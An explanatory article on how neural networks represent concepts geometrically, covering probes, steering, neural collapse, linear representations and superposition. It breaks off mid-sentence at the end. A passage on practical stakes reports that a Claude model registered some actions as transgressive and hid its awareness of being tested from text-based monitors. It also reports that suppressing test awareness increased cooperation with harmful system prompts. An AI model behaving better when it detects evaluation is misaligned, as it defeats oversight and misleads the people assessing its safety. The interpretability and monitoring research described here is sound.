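# How neural networks represent concepts: points, subspaces, curved manifolds and attractors, and what changes with scale

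## What it means to give a concept a shape

Artificial neural networks, including today's language models, compute with long lists of numbers. A language model turns each input word into such a list, then transforms the list step by step until it can predict the next word. Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, a list of several thousand numbers fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Concept geometry is the study of how these points are arranged when their inputs have something in common, such as mentioning a Monday or being in French. Researchers have proposed that the points for a concept gather at single locations, spread along straight lines or flat planes, follow a curve, or fall into regions towards which the network moves nearby points. These proposals overlap, and part of the dispute comes from confusing where the points are with what the network does to them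 next.

### From a word to a point

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network used in large language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Monday" is one token in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model looks up the token's embedding, a stored list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the list for "Monday" comes to reflect the words before it. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

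A layer adds its result to the list it receives and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ, for one position in the text, as

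$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers (a vector) and each Δ is what one part of the layer contributes. After the last layer, the model converts $h$ into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one position in the text. The word "Monday" in a sentence therefore has one activation per layer. In another sentence, its activations are somewhat different because attention has mixed in information from different surrounding words. Each list has hundreds of entries in small models and, according to Elhage and colleagues, tens of thousands in large ones.

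The individual numbers in a residual stream activation usually have no clear meaning on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would change all of these numbers but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. The rotation would also preserve the distances and angles between activations, which make up a shape.

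### Seven days on a circle

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) adopts the definition of a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. Less formally, a concept is a property that inputs can share and that can take one of several values. The day of the week, which has seven possible values, has become the field's standard example.

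Researchers locate the seven values by averaging activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote twenty sentence templates such as "On {day}, she missed her train", filled each with every day of the week in turn, and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The mean of the activations for one day is that day's centroid. Averaging cancels much of what the missed train and the other details contribute, and leaves what the sentences for that day have in common.

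Seven centroids in thousands of dimensions must be flattened before anyone can look at them, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions gives a flat picture. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) drew such pictures for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and the days lay around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The order also holds in the full space, which matters because a flat picture can mislead. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order, which is unlikely to be luck because seven points allow 360 different closed routes.

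The four views describe this same arrangement differently:

- On the point view, the model has seven separate locations. An activation near the Monday centroid means Monday, and the gaps between centroids mean nothing in particular.
- On the subspace view, a few directions carry the day. How far an activation reaches along each of them identifies the day, while other directions carry the rest of the sentence. The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this idea.
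- On the manifold view, the circle itself is the representation. The angle around it encodes the day, and a point between the Monday and Tuesday centroids ought to mean something in between, perhaps late on Monday.
- On the attractor view, there are seven regions, and later layers pull the states inside each one together. A slightly displaced Monday ends up being treated as Monday all the same.

These views are partly compatible. Any seven points fit inside a flat set of at most six dimensions, and a circle fits inside a plane, so finding that the weekdays lie in a plane is consistent with both the point view and the manifold view. You can also draw a closed curve through any seven points. The manifold view adds something only if the parts of the curve between the days matter, either because real inputs land there or because the model responds to them as intermediate values.

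### Position and movement

The point, subspace and manifold views are claims about geometry: where activations lie at a given layer. The attractor view is a claim about dynamics, meaning what the layers do to an activation once it is there. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write the dynamics of a transformer as

$$H^{(l+1)} = F^{(l)}\left(H^{(l)}\right)$$

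where $H^{(l)}$ collects the activations for every position in the text at layer $l$, and $F^{(l)}$ is everything that the layer does to them. The small $l$ on the $F$ matters. Each layer applies a different function, whereas an attractor in the strict sense is a set towards which states move when one function acts again and again. Nishikawa and colleagues accordingly use "basin" in a weaker sense, for a set of states that lead to the same output, and state that they do not mean the basin of a true attractor.

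The positions of the centroids don't determine the dynamics, meaning how later layers transform an activation. Two models could arrange the weekdays in identical circles, yet one could treat the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as a blend of the two days while the other moved it to one of them. To tell the models apart, one has to set an activation to the halfway point and run the remaining layers.

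Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday centroids at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an activation around the curve in equal steps and measured how much each step changed the residual stream at layer 28. The change was small near each day and large between days. They also examined 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday to see whether activations from ordinary sentences ever fall between the days. After they subtracted the shift that each context applies equally to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters.

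In this model, the days sit on a circle in calendar order, inside a low-dimensional subspace, and later layers treat the neighbourhood of each day as a unit. The point, subspace, manifold and attractor descriptions therefore all hold at once. The finding does count against the stronger claim that the model uses the circle as a continuous scale, with a meaning at every angle. Some caution is needed even there, because weekdays have only seven values and are therefore likely to look discrete, whereas colour or temperature might give a different result. Gupta and colleagues also doubt whether low sensitivity is a fully reliable sign of a region that the model really uses.

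### Reading a concept, and changing it

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It computes $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $x$ plus a constant, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the result is high when the concept is present and low otherwise. For the weekdays, Engels and colleagues trained a probe with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle.

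If a probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where a model had given the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in transformers that count objects in images, probes could extract little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer.

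That second kind of test, in which the researcher alters an activation during a run and watches the output, is an intervention. Steering is the most common form. In its simplest version one takes the difference between two centroids and adds it:

$$x' = x + c_{\text{Tuesday}} - c_{\text{Monday}}$$

If the model then continues as though the sentence had mentioned Tuesday, later layers must depend on something that the change affected. Engels and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They set the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this moved the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

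*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-ten addition to add days or months, rather than, say, adding two days by turning two-sevenths of the way around the circle. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. The circle is present at the token that names the day or month, but the researchers found no circle for the answer at layer 18, where the model combines that token with the number to be added. When they transplanted the relevant part of the activation into a plain sum such as "a+b=", the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. This is compatible with the earlier result, because changing the circle changes which day the model starts from but doesn't show how the model gets from there to the answer.

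One more tool needs no labels at all. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them,

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

with most of the strengths $f_i$ equal to zero. Researchers then look at which inputs switch on which entry, and often find that an entry corresponds to something recognisable. Engels and colleagues first came across the weekday circle by grouping dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, though how well these dictionaries cope with curves in general is in dispute.

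Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to compare the dictionary entries that align with a probe to those that affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked the 16,384 entries of a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct twice, once by how closely they aligned with a truthfulness probe and once by how strongly the model's True or False answer responded to them. Twelve entries appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing entries that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random entries. The probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour, so even a direction that passes an intervention test can consist largely of parts that the model barely uses.

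### Depth, size and the practical stakes

The shape of a concept may change with depth, from early to late layers within a network, or with size, between networks that differ in width, number of layers or number of parameters. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the weekday circle at layer 28 instead of layer 2, the output changed much more smoothly, since few layers remained to exaggerate some steps and dampen others. Size can be examined by comparing GPT-2 with the much larger Mistral 7B. GPT-2 has a weekday circle, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday sums in tests by Engels and colleagues, while Mistral 7B solved 31. A model can evidently have a shape without the skill one might expect to go with it. However, the two models also differ in their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

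Developers already use activations to monitor their models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company has deployed such probes. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document that reports a model's safety tests) lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools of its alignment assessment. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported signs in the activations that the model registered some of its actions as transgressive while carrying them out. It also found that the model did not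 always put its awareness of being tested into words, so a monitor that reads only the model's text would sometimes miss that awareness.

How well probes and monitors work depends partly on the shape of the concept. A probe with one output measures position along one direction. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a probe along the direction pointing at Wednesday identifies that day well enough, but its readings for Tuesday and Thursday are nearly identical to each other. A monitor that had to tell all seven days apart would therefore need at least two outputs.

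Steering runs into a similar difficulty. A straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts through the middle of the circle, where none of the seven centroids lies. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows what can go wrong, using a small model that predicts images of a car on a hill. The car's position forms a curve in activation space. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hill, but steering in a straight line garbled the predicted image or made the car jump to another spot. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes that people who steer models should look for the right geometry before the right direction. Steering tests can also mislead in regions that absorb small changes. A tester who tries a gentle push and sees no effect may conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, when a slightly harder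 push would have carried the activation across a boundary and changed the answer.

Mistakes of this kind could affect safety assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a result from Anthropic's audit of that model. When Anthropic inhibited internal representations associated with being tested, some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts, became modestly more common. Anthropic took this as some indication that the model might behave worse in real use than in its evaluations. If the intervention inhibited only part of the model's representation of being tested, the measured increase may be an underestimate.

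## Concepts as points and clouds of points

On the point view, a new activation counts as Monday if it is closer to the Monday centroid than to any other day's centroid. This idea is older than modern neural networks, and it describes some image classifiers almost exactly. It fits language models less well, because most of the variation in their activations comes from the context, not the concept.

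### Prototypes and nearest centroids

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, according to which people decide whether something is a bird by how closely it resembles a typical bird. Membership comes in degrees, so a robin is a better example than a penguin. Peter Gärdenfors later described concepts geometrically. In his conceptual spaces, objects are points, the dimensions are qualities such as weight or pitch, and natural concepts occupy convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Prototypes produce such regions because assigning every object to its nearest prototype divides the space into convex cells with flat walls.

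The walls are flat because of some simple algebra. For an activation $h$ and the centroid $\mu_c$ of concept $c$,

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c + \|\mu_c\|^2$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every concept, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of $h\cdot\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_c\|^2$. This is a weighted sum plus a constant, like a linear probe, except that the centroid itself supplies the weights and nobody has to train anything. (Some researchers call centroids attractors, although an average can't show whether states move towards it.)

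Word vectors made the point view popular in language research. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with related meanings end up close together. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) calls the treatment of concepts as stable geometric objects the dominant view in machine learning. One weakness of a fixed vector is that "bank" gets the same location whether it refers to rivers or money. In a transformer, each occurrence of "bank" has its own activation, and the word has a single location only if those activations are averaged.

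### Neural collapse

The best evidence for the point view comes from image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the photographs of ImageNet. They continued long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. The networks keep changing at that stage because training can still raise their confidence in the right answers. In the last layer before the final classifier, four things happened together:

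1. The activations of the training images in each class shrank towards their centroid.
2. The centroids, measured from the average of all the classes, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as such an arrangement allows.
3. The final classifier's list of weights for each class lined up with that class's centroid.
4. The network's decisions came to match the nearest-centroid rule.

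Papyan and colleagues named the process neural collapse. They also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the final classifier is optimal for the collapsed activations, under either of two standard definitions of optimal.

The evenly spread centroids form a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. Their angle follows from a short calculation. Let $u_1, \dots, u_C$ be the centroids of $C$ classes, measured from their common average and scaled to length one. Vectors measured from their own average sum to zero, so if every pair has the same angle θ,

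$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{c} u_c\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For three classes the cosine is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. For ten it is about −0.11, or 96 degrees, and for a thousand classes the centroids are almost at right angles.

The *average* cosine is −1/(C−1) for any C centred points of equal length, however irregularly they are arranged. Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that an average near this value is therefore no evidence of a learned structure. The original finding still holds, because Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the cosines varied between pairs, and this variation fell towards zero.

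Test accuracy rose between the moment of zero training error and the end of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset tested, usually by less than a percentage point. But collapse does not reliably accompany better performance. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, failed to collapse on test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse on the training images went with worse test performance. So the tightest version of the point view describes how a network represents its training images better than it describes how the network represents new ones.

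### Looking for collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in 230 small models, with up to 205 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The conditions were poor for collapse. Classes can be spaced perfectly evenly only if they outnumber the dimensions by at most one, but the stories used 29,233 different tokens and the widest models had 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens were far more common than others. Training stopped after at most ten passes through the data, long before the stage at which image classifiers collapse. The same context can also have several continuations. Over half of the text sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma.

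In larger models the centroids spread more uniformly over a sphere, and the nearest centroid agreed more often with the model's prediction. But the angles between centroids did not become equal, and the final layer's weights did not line up with the centroids. Wu and Papyan also compared 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest-centroid rule accounted for about half of the variation in how well these models predicted unseen text, so this agreement is related to performance even when size is fixed.

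They also reported that the spread within each class shrank dramatically with size. This result is weak evidence that large models collapse.

Their measure divides the spread by the squared distance between centroids twice, so doubling every activation cuts the measure to a quarter even though the shape is unchanged. Abrahao found that the same extra division had produced a spurious trend with size in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

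The newer version splits the total variance into shares, which don't depend on the units:

$$\text{total} = \text{spread within each token} + \text{spread of tokens within a category} + \text{spread of categories}$$

Here "within each token" covers all the contexts that precede the same next token, and the categories are ten groups of tokens with similar centroids. Abrahao measured the shares of the variance near the end of 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Contexts within a token accounted for 79–91% in all but one model, and categories for 4–12%. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had 69% and 28%. The shares showed no consistent trend with size. In the Pythia family, the within-token share was 82.5% in the smallest model and 88.5% in the largest.

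Longer training doesn't produce a steady collapse either. In Pythia, the share for categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5–7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

The spread has good reason to persist, because many contexts have several plausible continuations, and gathering all the contexts for one next token at a single point would discard what distinguishes them. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that such a collapse does not minimise the training objective. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proved that if the choice between them depends on context, the activations must spread by at least an amount proportional to the information context gives about the choice. In the trained models, token centroids were further apart in categories where context mattered more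 (a correlation of 0.76 after controls). The total spread showed no such relation, so the claim that stored context makes up the largest share of the variance remains an interpretation.

### How many clouds fit in a space

The centroid of a concept's cloud of points leaves out the cloud's size and shape. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, worked out how size and shape affect a linear classifier. They use "manifold" to mean all the activations for one object, such as those for a dog in every pose, whether or not the set is smooth.

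Their starting point is a result by Thomas Cover about single points. Take $P$ points in $N$ dimensions and divide them into two groups. For points in general position, the number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

out of $2^P$. Four points in a plane allow 8 of 16. When there are exactly twice as many points as dimensions, half of all divisions are separable, and in high-dimensional spaces the change around this ratio is abrupt. Below two points per dimension almost every division works, and above it almost none does. The capacity of a set of points, written $\alpha = P/N$ at the transition, is therefore 2.

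Clouds are harder to separate than single points, because each cloud must lie entirely on one side of the boundary. If each cloud consists of $M$ unrelated points, capacity falls to $2/M$. If each extends without limit in $D$ directions, capacity is $1/(D+\tfrac{1}{2})$, or about 0.05 for 20 directions. The capacity for real clouds lies between these extremes and the capacity for single points.

To place them, Chung and colleagues used the fact that each cloud constrains the best boundary through at most one point, its anchor point. The anchor point shifts when the other clouds move or change groups. The radius $R$ of a cloud is the typical distance of its anchor points from its centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The dimension $D$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the anchor points vary. In symbols,

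$$R^2 = \left\langle \|s\|^2 \right\rangle, \qquad D = \left\langle (t\cdot \hat{s})^2 \right\rangle$$

where $s$ is the anchor point measured from the centre, $\hat{s}$ is its direction, $t$ is a random vector that stands for the influence of the other clouds, and the brackets denote averages. For clouds of more than about five dimensions, these two numbers nearly determine the capacity:

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0\!\left(\frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right)$$

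The function $\alpha_0(\kappa)$ is the capacity for single points when each must be at least a distance κ from the boundary. It equals 2 at κ = 0 and falls as κ grows. When $R\sqrt{D}$ is large, the formula simplifies to $\alpha \approx (1 + 1/R^2)/D$, so halving the dimension doubles the capacity. A cloud in 100 dimensions behaves much like a point only if its radius is about 0.1 or less.

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied the theory to networks trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, they measured clouds for 50 classes at a time, using the images that the network classified most confidently. The dimension dropped from more than 80 near the input to roughly 20 just before the final classifier, though in some tests it rose in the middle layers first. The radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8.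 Putting these values into the simplified formula gives a capacity of roughly 0.02 at the start and 0.13 at the end. Capacity improved very little in an untrained copy of AlexNet or for clouds made by shuffling images between classes, so the gain comes from training and from real similarities within each class.

Most of the gain in capacity came from the drop in dimension. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the clouds with balls that had the measured dimension but kept the original radius, the balls reached 55% to 90% of the full capacity, depending on the layer. Balls with the measured radius and the original dimension improved only slightly. The centres of the clouds also became less correlated in later layers, which helped too.

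AlexNet classifies images well with a capacity of 0.13, far below the 2 that a fully collapsed network would reach, so networks can separate concepts without turning them into points. Capacity does not directly measure usefulness, because it concerns arbitrary groupings of classes, such as dogs and teapots against cats and cars. A network that also had to identify a dog's pose would need to keep some of the spread within the dog class.

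### When the prompt changes format

The main objection to the point view is that a concept's location can depend on how one asks about it. This objection comes from work on in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Earlier, Todd and colleagues had added up the outputs of certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, and found that the resulting vector encodes the task. Inserting the vector for antonyms while a model reads "fast:" makes it answer "slow". This function vector looks like a location for the concept "antonym".

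Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, extracted function vectors from two Llama 3.1 models using open questions in two languages and multiple-choice questions. Open questions gave similar vectors for the same concept in both languages, but with multiple-choice questions, the vectors for different concepts clustered together. Their larger follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), covered seven concepts and four models, and found that a concept's function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions.

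The difference affects what the model writes. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the antonym vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the one from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because those questions' answer options begin with one.

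Some concepts do have a more stable location. Opiełka and colleagues selected other heads, whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. It raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from. But when the formats matched, its effects were generally smaller than the other method's, and the two methods selected almost entirely different heads. The 2025 study also found no stable vector for "previous" or "next". Prompts for those concepts grouped by familiar lists, such as weekdays or the alphabet, or by whether they used words or letters.

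Defenders of centroids can reply, with some force, that a centroid only summarizes a cloud, and that multiple-choice prompts and open questions have different averages because they sample different parts of it. If a format adds the same vector to every concept, two activations for "antonym" from different formats may be far apart, but the differences between concepts within each format are unchanged. Gupta and colleagues relied on this when they subtracted the shift that each sentence applied to all seven weekdays and found seven clusters. Function vectors are also sums over a few selected heads, so their instability doesn't prove that centroids of whole activations are equally unstable.

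The reply works only to the extent that context moves all concepts alike. Hu and colleagues tested this with about a thousand words in 23 language models. They compared each word's activation in a neutral sentence with its activation in sentences about, for example, its category or the feelings it evokes. The shifts typically lay 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, whereas unrelated shifts would lie about 90 degrees from it. Part of the shift is therefore common to all words, and subtracting it should help, but a substantial part is specific to each word. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. No single correction can undo the shift for every cloud, although the differences between centroids should change less with context than the centroids themselves.

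## Concepts as directions and flat subspaces

The subspace view concerns the difference a concept makes to an activation, so it matters little that context can move the activation far from the concept's centroid. For example, changing a text from English to French should add roughly the same vector to the activation, whatever else the text is about.

### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

Word vectors made this idea famous. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" nearly matched the step from "king" to "queen", so one could solve analogies by arithmetic:

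$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}$$

How well word vectors solve analogies depends heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies in one evaluation but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

The arithmetic works for a statistical reason. Word vectors roughly encode the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that replacing a male word with its female counterpart multiplies the odds of appearing near "she" by the same factor for monarchs as for commoners. The logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, so the change in gender adds the same vector in both cases. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*,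 credit Korchinski and colleagues with a similar argument that discrete attributes such as gender must produce parallelograms. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that training language models by gradient descent to predict the next token also favours linear representations, at least in a simplified model of how concepts generate text.

Elhage and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) for the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept the network uses has its own direction, and a weak version, in which some do. Known counterexamples to the strong version include the circular representation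 of weekdays and some small recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) that store the positions of tokens in concentric layers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it can still be true if one concept in one model lacks its own direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linear representation to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset.

### Four claims under one name

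Most researchers who use the hypothesis picture an activation as a weighted sum,

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

where $a_i$ is the vector for concept $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly the text expresses that concept. This picture usually comes with four claims:

1. Concepts add. A French question contains a vector for French and a vector for being a question, and neither alters the other.
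2. Strength is a length. A more positive film review moves the activation further along the same direction, without turning it.
3. A weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover $z_i$, so a linear probe works.
4. Adding $a_i$ to the activation makes the model behave as though the text expressed concept $i$ more strongly.

The fourth claim follows from the first two if later layers use the concept, because adding $a_i$ is the same as raising $z_i$. The third does not follow, because the vectors for other concepts can change the probe's output.

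A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, and looked for the state of the board in its activations. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99% in the fourth of the network's seven layers, according to Lee and colleagues. Black and white swap these roles at every move, so no fixed direction separates black discs from white ones.

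### Angles and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected three of the senses in which people call a concept linear: pairs of words differ by a common vector, a probe can measure the concept, and an added vector can change it. Their argument concerns the last layer, where a model scores each possible next token $y$ by the product $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$. Here λ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is a stored output vector for the token. The formula for turning scores into probabilities then gives

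$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point the same way, a linear probe (a single weighted sum of the activation) predicts the log odds within every such pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair. In the steering sense, adding a vector $v$ to λ changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by $v\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. To steer gender cleanly, $v$ should have a positive product with gender differences like this one and a zero product with differences in anything that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation or the choice between English and French. These conditions don't require $v$ to point the same way as the difference between the words.

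Training doesn't determine the angle between two concepts' directions, although people usually use that angle to judge whether the concepts are independent. Suppose the gender difference is (1, 0) and the English–French difference is (1, 1), which puts them 45 degrees apart. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first in every output vector turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. This transformation is a shear, which can change angles, unlike a rotation. If one also adds the first coordinate to the second in every final activation, all the products $\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)$ stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. Training adjusts the model only through those probabilities, so it can't favour the right angle over the 45 degrees.

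Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose the inner product (the rule for computing lengths and angles) to suit the meaning. A *causal* inner product is one under which any two concepts that can vary freely of each other are at right angles. To find one without testing every pair of concepts, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept says nothing about its value on the other. This leads to

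$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where Cov(γ) describes how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. In effect, one first "whitens" the space, stretching and squeezing it until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then measures ordinary angles. After whitening, the vector that reads a concept and the vector that steers it coincide. The formula isn't the only one that meets their conditions. As many free parameters remain as the space has dimensions, and the researchers set them to the simplest value.

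They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction, which they built only from pairs of words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia. In a steering test, the model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" changed from "king" to "queen" as they added more of the gender vector, and "king" soon dropped out of the top five.

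The theory covers only one layer, which isn't the one where steering seems to work best. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering for sentiment peak in the middle layers and weaken towards the last layer. In practice, researchers mostly use the ordinary inner product, often with sensible results. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that this works because gradient descent tends to place independent concepts almost at right angles. The choice of inner product still affects what people mean by the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

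### Superposition

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Text expresses far more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposed way around the limit: the network gives concepts directions that are only nearly at right angles, and tolerates some confusion between them. (Whether the neurons of trained networks really are in superposition is itself in dispute.)

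A plane shows how this works. Give three concepts the directions

$$a_1=(1,\,0),\qquad a_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad a_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

at 120 degrees from each other, and read each concept by taking the product of the activation with its direction. If a text expresses only concept 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The last two should be zero, and the error is called interference. It does no harm here, because a neuron that outputs zero for any negative input would remove it. If concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both are still detectable but at half strength. If all three occur together, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored concepts are active in any one text.

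With more dimensions, the directions can be closer to right angles. In 16 dimensions, for example, we can combine the 16 coordinate axes with 16 directions whose entries are all +¼ or −¼, with signs chosen so that these added directions are at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two of the 32 directions is then 0, ¼ or −¼. If at most two concepts are active, at full strength, the reading is at least 0.75 for an active concept and at most 0.5 for an inactive one, so a threshold of 0.6 always separates them. With three active, the reading can be as low as 0.5 for an active concept and as high as 0.75 for an inactive one, so no threshold works for all combinations.

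### How many concepts fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how this trade-off behaves in general. They ask how many dimensions $d$ a network needs to store $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. Each concept has a representation vector $a_i$, which the network adds to the activation, and a probe vector $b_i$, which reads the concept back. The reading is

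$$\hat z_i = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Garg and colleagues require the reading to be within ε of the true strength for every concept and every permitted combination.

The answer depends on how the network is allowed to decode. If any method will do, a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that

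$$d = O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough. The decoder searches, among all the combinations of strengths that would produce the activation, for the one with the smallest total strength. A linear probe can't carry out such a search. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that

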